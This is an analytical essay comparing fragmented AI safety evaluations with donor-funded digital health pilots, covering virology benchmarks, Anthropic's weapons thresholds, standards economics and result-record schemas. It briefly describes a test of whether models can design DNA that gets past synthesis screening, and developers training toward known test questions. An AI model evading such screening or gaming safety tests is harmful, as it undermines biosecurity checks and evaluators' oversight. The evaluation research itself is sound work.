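# Fragmented AI safety evaluation and the lessons of donor-funded digital health pilots

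## AI safety tests, digital health pilots and the question of comparing them

An AI safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a particular kind of harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Governments, foundations and research groups pay for or run many others. The results are often hard to compare and even harder to combine.

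Public health has had what looks like a similar problem. Between about 2005 and 2010, donors paid for many digital health pilots, which were small trials of phone or computer tools in a health service, usually with a fixed end date. In *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*, Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018) recall that these projects often aimed only to show that an idea was feasible. They left mostly stand-alone systems and little evidence of their effect on health. Few became national services, and Uganda's government imposed a moratorium on new projects until they met stated conditions.

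Whether AI safety evaluation is repeating the failure of donor-funded digital health pilots depends largely on what a test and a pilot each involve, and on what exactly went wrong in digital health.

### One AI test, from question to decision

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI models. Its tasks are multiple-choice virology questions that include images. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety.

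Evaluators run the questions through an evaluation harness, software that puts them to a model, collects its answers and scores them. They also choose the settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. Their work includes elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on questions it could answer. For this reason Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took several of its weapons-related scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version with the safeguards against harmful answers removed.

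Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable. The company considers the score alongside other evidence, including two long virology tasks and sessions in which specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help. It uses this evidence to judge whether the model crosses CB-1, a threshold in its own safety policy. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 may cross this threshold, so it treats the model as if it had and applies matching protections, including filters that check requests in real time and defences against theft of the model.

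According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the document it publishes with each major model) for Claude Mythos 5, subject specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. That June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users got Mythos 5, without those extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the later models.

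Organisations also use each other's test results. The UK AI Security Institute and METR both tested Mythos 5. They are third-party evaluators, meaning they test AI models they did not develop, and Anthropic counts outside testers' findings among the inputs to its launch decision. When Anthropic compares its models with a competitor's, it generally copies the competitor's figures from published results or public leaderboards, so those figures reflect the competitor's choices of software and settings.

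The VCT has little influence on the decision in this example. The lowest Claude score that Anthropic discusses in the two cards is 0.47, more than twice the expert average, so a difference of a few hundredths would not change the safeguards.

### One health pilot, and where "pilotitis" came from

Rural clinics in Tanzania often ran out of malaria medicine even when the country's central stores had some, and district managers could not tell which clinics were short. *SMS for Life* (Barrington, Wereko-Brobby et al., 2010) reports a 21-week attempt to fix this with text messages at 129 health facilities in three districts, from October 2009 to February 2010.

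Every Thursday at two in the afternoon, one health worker at each facility received a text message requesting a stock count. The worker counted full boxes of each of the four dose packs of the main malaria drug, plus vials of injectable quinine, and texted back a code and a quantity for each. Replying was free, and workers who replied before five on Friday received some airtime. The district medical officer then received a weekly list of the facilities that had not replied and those that had run out. Someone in the district was responsible for moving medicine to those that had run out from facilities with ample stock.

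Five partners, including the health ministry, the drug maker Novartis and Vodafone, each paid for their own part. They had no shared budget or contract and had committed for less than a year. Over the 21 weeks, the share of facilities that lacked at least one of the five products fell from 78% to 26%. However, the trial had no comparison districts, and Novartis, which makes the main drug, led the pilot and employed the paper's first author.

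SMS for Life was one of the few pilots to expand nationwide, and by September 2011 it covered 5,014 public facilities in Tanzania. In *The challenge to avoid anti-malarial medicine stock-outs*, Mikkelsen-Lopez, Shango and colleagues (2014) found that over the next 15 months, an average of 29% of facilities had none of the main antimalarial. Tanzania received 10.9 million doses in 2012 against a forecast need of 14.4 million, a shortfall that redistributing stock in response to text messages could not make up.

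Many digital health pilots have been launched, but they rarely become permanent or national services, a pattern the health sector calls pilotitis. *Ten lessons learnt*, an account of handing a large mobile health programme to a national government, describes small projects that "never scale and die the day the original funding runs out".

The word "pilotitis" is older than its use for phone projects. Kuipers, Humphreys and colleagues (2008), writing about primary care in rural Australia in *Collaborative review of pilot projects to inform policy*, searched for it online. The first ten results included records from the UK House of Commons, the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Assembly and the Australian Senate, all about health services. By May 2012, according to Chamberlain, who worked for the charity BBC Media Action, speakers at a mobile health summit in Cape Town were complaining of "pilot-itis".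 *Taking mHealth Solutions to Scale* (Franz-Vasdeki, Pratt and colleagues, 2015) presents the word as a response to isolated mobile health projects, but cites the 2008 paper for it. A blog post in Harvard School of Public Health's *mHealth for Maternal Health* series instead traces "mHealth pilotitis" to a review in the journal PLOS Medicine, but the parliamentary records show that the review cannot be the origin of the word itself.

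The meaning of "pilotitis" changed over time, which affects who gets the blame. Kuipers and colleagues used it to mean the dissatisfaction of funders, officials and service providers with pilots that may well have worked but led to no lasting change. Under that definition, the fault can lie as easily with a government that failed to adopt a good project as with the project itself.

### Where separate efforts stop fitting together

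Two tests, or two health projects, can be incompatible at five different layers.

| Layer | AI safety evaluation | Digital health |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | A kind of harm, and the score that stands for it | Indicator, such as the share of facilities out of stock |
| Software | Evaluation harness | Application on the phone or server |
| Record of results | Results schema: agreed fields for who ran a test, on which model, with what settings and what score | Data format, such as a code and a quantity for each medicine |
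| Published report | System card or research paper | Reporting form, such as a weekly list for the district |
| Threshold for action | The result at which a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back | Response rule: when to reorder or move stock |

Tanzania provides an example at the first layer, because the pilot's 26% and the national 29% used different definitions of a stock-out. The pilot counted a facility as out of stock if it lacked any one of five products. Mikkelsen-Lopez and colleagues counted only facilities that lacked all four packs of the main drug, since health workers can split or combine packs when just one size is missing. Every facility in the 29% would also have counted under the pilot's rule, so the national situation was worse than a comparison of the two figures suggests. AI benchmarks have the same problem. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*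 (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate. What counts as a fail varies from a biased answer to a successful attack on the model's safeguards, so a 10% failure rate on one benchmark can't be compared with a 10% failure rate on another. An organisation that issues an evaluation suite, a collection of benchmarks or other tests, can standardise these definitions within the suite but not across tests issued by others.

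The VCT is a good example for the software layer. Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026 to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new one their order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for the weapons threshold, and that seems right, as both models are far above the expert average and gaps this small may be noise. But the reversal is a problem for anyone who wants to know which model is better at virology. The ranking lacks comparability, which requires that differences between scores reflect the models and not the way people tested them.

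Records also contain more mundane errors. Some Tanzanian facilities reported figures about thirty times too high. The researchers assumed that these facilities had counted blister packs instead of boxes, and divided the figures by thirty. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes in one place that all the evaluations ran on the final version of the model, and in another that several scores come from the earlier version without safeguards. A reader cannot tell which version scored the 0.58. A results schema with a field for the model version would make this clear.

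Labrique and colleagues report that health projects each described their work in their own terms, so donors and governments could not tell the projects apart and then paid for the same thing twice. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization later commissioned guidelines on what a published study of a mobile health project should describe.

Thresholds for action can differ even when the measurement and reporting are the same. All three Tanzanian districts had the same indicator, application, message format and weekly report. Managers in Lindi Rural saw the first counts, placed an emergency order and had eliminated stock-outs by week eight. Kigoma Rural placed no emergency orders, and 42% of its facilities were still out of one dose pack at the end. Anthropic's thresholds have also changed over time. One of its tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get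 past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. In June 2026, a model that evaded every screening method for a single pathogen would have raised "high concern". By September, a model had to meet all the grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method to do so. The change may only correct the wording, but the same result could be judged differently under the two rules.

Fragmentation probably causes different main problems in the two fields. Health projects needed interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to exchange data and use it without re-entering it or guessing at its meaning. *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 2013) points out that a patient with two conditions would have to juggle several unconnected applications. Many health ministries now use DHIS2, open-source software, as their national database of routine health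 statistics, and if a project cannot feed such a database, its clinics have to enter everything twice. An AI safety test score is a single number that anyone can copy into a table, so the danger is that people will compare scores that are not comparable.

### Duplication, incompatibility, abandonment and useful variety

Fragmentation means that many separate efforts address the same need but produce outputs that cannot be compared or combined. People who complain about it tend to conflate four things that are not equally bad.

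Duplication means two efforts do the same work for the same need. In digital health it was mostly wasteful. Chamberlain describes small pilots across Asia and Africa that often tested similar applications and left government health departments confused. In AI safety testing, duplication can be useful, because a second group that repeats a measurement may catch an error in the first, provided the two results are comparable. Incompatibility means that results or systems don't fit together at one of the five layers, and it wastes a repeat that could have been useful.

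An effort is abandoned when it ends while the need for it remains. Tomlinson and colleagues report that about 23 of 36 mobile health initiatives in Uganda in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot phase. The count does not show how many of the 23 deserved to continue. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-screening test because it increasingly doubts that the results meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work in biology, and ending a test for that reason is good practice. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare in Cambodia* recommends that pilots have explicit criteria for continuing, expanding, adapting or stopping, which would at least let outsiders tell whether a pilot ended by decision or because its funding lapsed.

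That leaves useful variety, which means different approaches to a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, or different instruments for different needs. Franz-Vasdeki and colleagues argue that early mobile health needed small projects in order to learn about the technology, and that some projects serve one place or purpose and should never grow. *Could “lessons learnt” from pilots help improve sustainability?*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, defends pilots as a way to learn about an idea before committing more money. That defence holds only for a time. Patty Mechael, then head of the mHealth Alliance, told the Harvard School of Public Health's series that further pilots were justified only for a completely new use of the technology. AI testing seems to be at an earlier stage. Anthropic's multiple-choice questions, long tasks and expert sessions all test for the same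 weapons risk and produce results that nobody can combine, yet the company would know less if it dropped all but one of them.

### What would count as evidence

The number of AI safety tests is therefore weak evidence that the field is repeating the problems of digital health pilots. It would be much stronger evidence if two competent groups tested the same model for the same harm, reached different answers, could not explain why, and left a company or government to act on whichever report it happened to read. It would also count as evidence if funders kept paying for near-identical tests without knowing about one another, or if tests that people still relied on stopped when a grant ran out.

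Evidence on the other side would include disagreements that shrink once both groups use the same settings, and tests that look redundant on a list but measure different harms. In a joint testing exercise, several national AI institutes run agreed tests on the same models and compare methods and results. Such an exercise can produce evidence of either kind. Much depends on whether the institutes change how they test afterwards.

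But agreement alone is not enough. SMS for Life had common standards and national reach, but clinics still ran out of medicine. Similarly, every laboratory could adopt the same harness and results schema for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues note that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

The comparison also needs evidence that some measure worked in digital health. Two candidates are Uganda's moratorium and donor alignment, in which donors fund a country's own plan and systems instead of separate ones of their own. If such measures achieved little, the comparison offers a warning but no remedy. If they succeeded, part of the reason may be that a health ministry can refuse to let a project operate in its clinics, and nobody has that kind of authority over AI safety tests worldwide.

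## Theories of why separate funders build incompatible systems, and when variety helps

Funders can each make a sensible choice on their own and still produce incompatible AI safety tests or digital health projects. Economists have worked out several ways this happens, and when it would be a mistake to push everyone onto one system.

### Two games about a shared format

A shared format for results is close to what economists call a public good, because one group's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone out. When a funder publishes its results in a format others can read, everyone who works with such results benefits, including groups that have published nothing. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that everyone needs infrastructure for AI evaluation, but no single organisation gains enough from it to build it alone.

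*Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) describes two problems that can leave a public good unbuilt, the isolation paradox and the assurance problem. The paper is about how much a society should save, but two funders choosing a format can face either problem.

In the isolation game, a funder that adopts the shared format gives each funder, itself included, 2 units of benefit but loses 3 units in credit and control. It loses credit because its results go into a common pool, and control because it can no longer change the format when it likes. In the assurance game, a funder that adopts also loses 3 units, but each funder gains 4 if both adopt and nothing otherwise. The table shows what one funder gains or loses.

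| The funder's choice | Isolation game, other adopts | Isolation game, other stays out | Assurance game, other adopts | Assurance game, other stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | −3 |
| Stay out | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the isolation game, a funder does 1 unit better by staying out, whatever the other does. So neither adopts, and both get 0 when they could each have had 1 by adopting. Talking doesn't solve this, because a funder still gains by breaking a promise to adopt. A larger group has the same problem, with more at stake. With ten funders, each adoption would give 2 units to all ten, so each would get 17 units (20 minus 3) if everyone adopted, but a funder would get 18 if it were the only one to stay out.

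Solving the isolation game requires enforcement or a reward, and here any penalty or reward above 1 unit is enough. A government could require the format, or a foundation could pay grantees extra for using it. Batzner and colleagues, who run a shared database of AI test results, offer co-authorship for significant contributions. That seems a suitable reward, since contributors give up some credit. They could also close the database to anyone who contributes nothing. A funder that stayed out would then get 0 whatever the other did, which turns the isolation game into an assurance game. But this would also shut out a small regulator that has no tests of its own and needs to read other people's.

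In the assurance game, the two funders need only an agreement that both believe. Adopting is worthwhile if a funder thinks the other is more than 75% likely to adopt, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. Promises are also easier to believe here, because a funder that plans to stay out gets 0 either way and gains nothing by lying. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested the effect of communication in *Communication in Coordination Games*. In games where one choice was less risky than the other, as staying out is here, players always reached the better outcome if both could send a message first, but not always if only one could. This suggests that a meeting at which every funder commits would work better than an announcement by one of them. Coordination is harder in large groups. If a format is worthwhile only when all ten funders adopt it, and they decide independently, each must think every one of the other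 nine about 97% likely to adopt.

Some industries have faced situations close to both games. In *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, Besen and Saloner (1988) contrast email vendors, who resisted a standard that would have let customers leave, with early carmakers, who all stood to gain from standards.

Neither game accounts for funders that already have their own formats and want them adopted. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) adds this by giving a private bonus to whichever side gets its own technology adopted. Suppose that in the assurance game the funder whose format wins pays only 1 unit instead of 3. It ends up with 3 units and the other funder with 1. Both would still rather agree on either format than have no agreement, but each has a reason to hold out for its own, and they will push harder as the bonus grows. Funders can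 therefore agree that a common format would be good for everyone and still spend years without one.

### What converters can fix

Funders can also keep their own formats and translate between them. Batzner and colleagues count at least 31 formats for published AI test results. Translating each format directly into every other would take 31 × 30 = 930 one-way converters. Translating them all into one common format would take 31, and translating back out would take another 31. Adding a thirty-second format would require 62 new converters under direct translation, but only one to translate it into the common format.

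Farrell and Simcoe point out that converters spare everyone the full cost of switching and the need to agree on a standard in advance. Whoever benefits from a converter usually pays for it. This can change the isolation game. If somebody else writes the converter and the funder keeps its own format, the funder's loss may fall from 3 units to less than 2, and it then gains by taking part even if no other funder does.

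But a converter can't recover information that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues' schema has few required fields, because a stricter one would have excluded many existing results. The database can therefore contain a correctly formatted score without the settings that produced it. A converter also can't reconcile two definitions of a stock-out, or two ideas of what counts as a dangerous answer.

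Converters also depend on cooperation. Farrell and Simcoe recount how the games company Atari built one so its customers could play Nintendo's games. Nintendo blocked it by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in each new game. An AI company can block conversion more easily, by publishing only its headline scores and withholding the test logs that a converter would need.

### Network effects and lock-in

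A common format becomes more useful as more groups use it, which economists call a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, model a buyer who will pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to the buyer on its own and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of sharing a network with *y* users. This extra value rises as the network grows, but each new user adds less than the one before. When two products are compatible, *y* counts the users of both instead of only one.

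Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would be better off with it. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits. For example, if one product has 900 users and its rival has 100, compatibility enlarges the first network by about 11% and the second tenfold, so the larger firm gains little and gives up its main advantage. By this reasoning, the organisations whose AI tests are already the most widely cited have the least to gain from a common format, and a newcomer's support for one is weak evidence that the field needs it.

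Network effects can also let early luck decide which technology wins, and the winner need not be the better one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, models two kinds of adopters who arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B, and each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters. Suppose the preference is worth 2 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who would have preferred B choose A, and B gains no more users. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo this lock-in.

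The typewriter keyboard is the famous example of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) explains that Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout while trying to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s other designs had removed that problem, but typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. David names three causes of lock-in: keyboards had to match typists' skills, a layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it, and retraining typists was costly. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. David concludes that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

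David may have been wrong about the keyboard. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak, the rival layout he had in mind. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the idea that QWERTY is inferior a misconception. Arthur's model doesn't depend on the keyboard story, but without that example, it is much less clear how often a poor standard wins in practice. In another paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can solve many network-effect problems. For instance, a technology's owner could pay early users to join. That argument seems weaker for an open format for AI test results, which has no owner to earn the money back.

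Lock-in should worry AI evaluators more when they standardise tests than when they standardise a results schema. If a schema turns out badly, someone can write a converter for the old records, so David's third cause is weak there. But an institute that has tested every model for three years with one set of questions can't go back and put better questions to models that their developers have since withdrawn. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that early adopters of a new standard also bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, which can hold back a better standard. If the new standard does spread, users of the old one are left stranded.

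Cabral and Kretschmer's *Standards battles and public policy* considers a policymaker who doesn't know which of two standards more people would prefer. A policymaker who cares only about present users should back the leading standard at once. One who cares only about future users should wait until the market is about to lock in, then back the trailing standard with enough support to halve the gap. If the lead is 20 adoptions, that means 10 adoptions of the trailing standard. This delays lock-in and gives people time to find out whether the leader is better, and if it is, it will probably win anyway. For policymakers between these extremes, the best policy may be to do nothing.

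The European Commission mandated a standard for second-generation mobile phones very early, while the United States left the choice to the market. Cabral and Kretschmer report that Europeans at first took up the phones faster and had better roaming, but that these advantages faded. Both competing third-generation standards were based on CDMA, the technology that had survived the contest in the American market.

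Committees tend to reach agreement more often than open competition does, but they take longer. Governments can move faster than committees. Farrell and Simcoe consider government involvement least controversial where coordination would bring large gains and the best solution is fairly clear. In highly technical fields, they warn that officials may lack expertise, industry may capture the process, and everyone may be stuck with the standard the government chose. AI safety testing is highly technical, and there is plenty of doubt about which tests are best.

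### When many different tests are better than one

These are arguments against unifying AI safety tests for now, or at least against choosing one as the standard. The most familiar argument is that variety allows independent replication. If a second group reaches the same conclusion with its own questions and software, that supports the conclusion much better than rerunning the first group's code, which would repeat any bug in it.

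Variety also protects against shared errors. Suppose each of two tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If both use the same poor prompts, which fail to elicit the ability, the chance may stay at 20%. However, more tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, at least one of two independent tests will raise one 19% of the time.

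A single official test would also be easy to train for. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on similar ones, or choose whichever version scored best, and the score would improve without the model becoming safer. This can also happen by accident, because published test questions can end up in training data. Several tests that change over time, some of them private, are much harder to prepare for.

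Variety can also help while the science is young, because it encourages the search for better methods. Cabral and Salant (2007), in *Evolving Technologies and Standardization*, model firms that each do research and jointly set standards. In their model, early standardisation gives each firm less reason to invest in research, because it can rely on the others' work. Competition between standards can also show that a single winner isn't needed. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Bluetooth, which began as a standard for home networks, lost that market to Wi-Fi, and found a use in headsets and keyboards. They borrow the term "standards swarms" for fields in which users value variety more than being on the same network.

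These are good arguments against using a single test, but they give little support to keeping incompatible records. Replication and catching errors depend on groups using different questions, prompts and experts. Keeping incompatible records as well adds nothing and can waste the replication. Batzner and colleagues' database keeps conflicting scores for the same model side by side, so groups can share a format without having to agree. Its schema also makes question-by-question data optional, so a group can report a private test without revealing the questions.

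A large number of groups does not guarantee independence. Ten groups that run the same questions through the same harness share the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence about the model.

The argument from search is harder to answer. A format can shape what people test, and a schema built around scores on fixed questions may not suit a week of interviews with virologists. Batzner and colleagues add fields in new versions without rewriting old records, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. But delaying a standard also causes problems. Egyedi, of Delft University of Technology, argues that public authorities find it difficult and costly to support two standards that do the same job. A regulator that must decide about a model this month also resembles Cabral and Kretschmer's impatient policymaker more than the patient one. On balance, it seems reasonable to standardise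 the record of a test early and the test itself late, if at all.

### Five conditions behind the failure in health

If these theories are right, donor-funded digital health pilots failed because of the circumstances funders and governments were in, and AI safety evaluation should fail in the same way only where it shares those circumstances. Five of them seem to matter most. The theories mainly support the first three. Testimony for the last two comes from Nsengimana and Stake (2023), in *Rebooting digital health in Africa*, an opinion piece sponsored by Medtronic LABS, a health software developer. Stake is co-president of Medtronic LABS, and Nsengimana is a former Rwandan technology minister who advises the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention.

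1. Funders gain more from projects of their own than from joining someone else's. This is the loss of credit and control in the isolation game, and it would explain why donors paid for near-identical pilots. Economists have also tested statistically whether aid does worse when many donors are involved. In AI evaluation, the signs would be grants that pay for new benchmarks but not for repeating or maintaining old ones, and researchers who build careers by launching tests. Funders that made the use of a shared format a condition of their grants would be evidence against it.

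2. Someone other than the funder bears the cost of joining systems together. In health it was often clinic staff, who had to enter the same figures twice. For AI, the question is who writes the converters and who pays them. There is some evidence already, as Batzner and colleagues report that researchers can need weeks to prepare other people's results before a large analysis can begin. If test developers routinely exported their results in a common format at their own expense, this condition would not hold.

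3. Nobody can refuse a project or set a format. A health ministry usually has this power on paper, and Uganda's eventually used it, but a ministry that depends on donors' money may hesitate to turn any away. To check for the same condition in AI, one would look for a body that can make developers or evaluators report in a particular way and that has actually done so. AI companies can refuse outside testers access to an unreleased model, which is a real power to say no. But a company has little reason to use it to make the testers' results comparable, and may prefer that they aren't.

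4. Upkeep ends with the grant. Nsengimana and Stake write that donors pay for a tool over a fixed period and then expect it to live on. Software needs constant maintenance, however, and they often come across installations of DHIS2 that are ten years old. AI tests probably go out of date faster, as Anthropic's update to the virology test suggests. The sign to look for is a test that people still cite although nobody has repaired its code or checked its questions since the funding ended.

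5. The host lacks the staff to take over. Nsengimana and Stake describe tools that died because no one could maintain or improve them, and governments that struggle to hire and keep engineers. They would have donors budget for the whole cost of owning a tool, including the cost of building up the people who run it. In AI evaluation the host would be a public institute or regulator. It would be in trouble if it could not rerun a contractor's test after the contract ended, or if it had to ask the company that made the model to explain the result.

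The conditions need not occur together. The first three are enough to produce duplicate and incompatible work, even in a rich country with permanent budgets and excellent engineers. Lapsed upkeep and missing staff lead to abandonment, and even a project compatible with every other system can be abandoned for these reasons. A common format would not fix either problem, and a ministry with more engineers would still have trouble with donors who each insist on a separate application.

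## Inventories of AI safety tests and their funders

If funders gain more from launching their own tests than from joining someone else's, the field should be full of tests that few people use. Several research groups have recently tried to list AI tests and their results, and they found many tests but poor records. It is harder to tell from their lists whether having so many tests is harmful.

### A catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks

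*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. One of its linked spreadsheets has a row for each benchmark, with its task, release date, number of questions, languages, licence, and links to its code and data. Another has a row for each metric, or kind of score a benchmark reports, with its formula and how it differs from the usual definition. Others cover the papers behind the benchmarks and the activity in their code repositories. To keep entries consistent, Solanke allowed only fixed terms in fields such as task type, and used an extraction prompt, apparently written for a language model, with instructions to record formulas and traceable sources. Solanke is the only author and reports no check of the entries by a second reader.

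The catalogue sorts its 195 benchmarks into four tiers. Low, Medium and High describe how complex a benchmark is. The top tier, Popular, overrides the other three when a benchmark has become a community standard or has a strong citation record. Only 7 benchmarks are in the top tier. This fits the idea that people launch tests more readily than they adopt them, although distinguishing popular benchmarks from merely well-known ones is partly a matter of judgement. Solanke's formal audit of the tiers also covered only an earlier set of 176 benchmarks.

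Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 test models only in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and more English benchmarks would not catch that. So a field can have too many tests of one kind and too few of another, which a total count does not show.

Solanke counts 137 benchmarks with stale code repositories and 96 with stale datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. These counts may not indicate the lapsed upkeep that ended many digital health tools, because Solanke doesn't define "stale" and a fixed list of questions with working code may need no changes for years. Staleness matters more when people still rely on a test, but the catalogue's totals don't separate benchmarks still in use from those nobody uses.

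Many benchmarks also lack peer review. According to Solanke, 36% circulate only as preprints. That share seems to leave out benchmarks whose place of publication is unknown, since the 46 preprints are only 24% of all 195 benchmarks. The paper that introduced AdvBench, a benchmark for attacks on models' safeguards, has more than 2,600 citations and is still a preprint.

New benchmark releases peaked at 57 in 2023, about four times the previous year's total, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that the field is moving from producing benchmarks to curating them. That may be right, but the figures imply about 47 new benchmarks in 2024, still far more than the 14 in 2022. A catalogue is also more likely to miss recent benchmarks that few people have cited yet. The same decline would appear if developers moved their testing in-house and kept the questions private.

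### One label for several measurements

The metrics sheet is the more original part of Solanke's work. It shows where two benchmarks use the same name for scores that measure different things.

NESSiE, a benchmark of basic safety failures, uses paired cases. In one case the model must withhold a piece of information, and in the other it must give information that the user is allowed to have. Software checks the answers for keywords. The Safe Score measures only whether the model withheld the forbidden information, so a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score. NESSiE therefore also has a joint score, which credits a model only when it gets both cases in a pair right.

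The Safety Score in CASTLE, a benchmark about students, measures whether answers are safe for the particular student asking, and it combines several dimensions with equal weight. A developer could raise a model's NESSiE score by making it more secretive, while its CASTLE score stayed the same or fell.

Refusal rates have a similar problem, and a high rate can also be good on one test and bad on another. Refusing harmful requests improves a model's score on SafetyPrompts, a benchmark for Chinese models, whereas OR-Bench counts refusals of harmless requests, so a high rate there is bad.

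Some of Solanke's other examples are less worrying. Several benchmarks report "accuracy" on different tasks, but few readers would equate 90% accuracy at sorting harmful messages with 90% accuracy on trivia. Solanke acknowledges that the evidence for label clashes is qualitative. Nobody has run a program over the whole sheet to count the labels with more than one meaning, so it is unclear whether the clashes affect a handful of widely read benchmarks or most of the 195.

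Solanke also found the reverse problem, in which one benchmark reports several differently named scores that come from nearly the same procedure. NESSiE's safe, helpful and joint scores all use the same keyword matching. If the matching is faulty, all three will be wrong, so they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

### How Every Eval Ever records a result

Solanke recommends that each benchmark come with a registry of what its metrics mean. Batzner and colleagues' *Every Eval Ever* project does something similar for individual results. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on its schema, and about 110 more commented informally. The schema includes a field if someone already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and others could be expected to report it in future.

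Each record describes one run of one model, and has the following parts.

| Part of the record | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Schema version, an identifier for the run, and when someone created the record | Yes |
| Time of the test | When the evaluator ran it | No |
| Source | Whether the score comes from a document or a direct run, and whether the tester was the developer, an independent party or the contributor | Yes |
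| Software | Name and version of the evaluation harness | Yes |
| Model | Developer and model name, plus the platform or local software that ran the model | Yes, except the platform and local software |
| Results | Test name, dataset, meaning of the metric, and score | Yes |
| Generation settings | Temperature (how random the answers are), maximum answer length and similar choices | No |
| Individual answers | Link to a file with each question, answer and score | No |

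The part on the metric's meaning covers the refusal-rate problem by recording the type of score, its range and whether lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a toxicity test where lower is better and poor on a coding test. The schema helps less with the safety-score problem, because a reader still has to go to the benchmark itself to learn what "safe" means there.

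Converters fill in the fields from the logs of three common harnesses: Inspect (from the UK AI Security Institute), HELM (from Stanford University) and the lm-eval harness. The Inspect converter takes the start time from the run statistics or, if that is missing, from the log's creation time. It takes the model's name from the settings, then checks the sample answers for a more exact one, so it can replace "gpt-4o-mini", reached through Microsoft's Azure service, with the dated version that answered. If another AI model graded the answers, the converter can also keep that model's name and its grading instructions.

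The other two converters have different obstacles. HELM spreads a run over at least four files and stores the averages in a fifth. If that file is missing, the converted record may have no overall score. The lm-eval harness records whether higher is better, so its converter has to reverse that value. When an individual answer has no numerical score, this converter enters a zero and marks the answer as incorrect. That seems a poor choice, because a researcher who later averaged the answers would count a failure of the scoring software as a failure of the model.

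Nobody edits a record once it is in the database. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. Faulty records get a retraction notice but also stay in the database. This protects anyone who has already published an analysis of the data. Few digital health pilots had anything comparable, and McCann's account of Uganda below suggests that the data was often lost when the project ended.

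### What the records leave out

By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results from AI tests of every kind. The results were in 31 formats and covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. None of the 25 benchmarks with the most results is mainly a safety test, so the database is better evidence about how people report AI tests in general than about safety testing.

The most striking gap is the inference platform, the service that ran the model, which is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of the results. This matters because the same model can give different answers when different companies host it. Much of the gap comes from research papers, which often omit such details. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a site built around research preprints. But the platform is usually missing elsewhere too. Even if every result with a named platform came from outside alphaXiv, those results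 would make up less than 4% of the non-alphaXiv total. A few small sources keep much better records, and when each of the 31 formats counts equally, the share with a named platform rises to 27%.

The number of models is also less reliable than it looks. The 25 most frequently tested include one model listed twice, as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604. They also include "Human", which is not a model, with 545 results.

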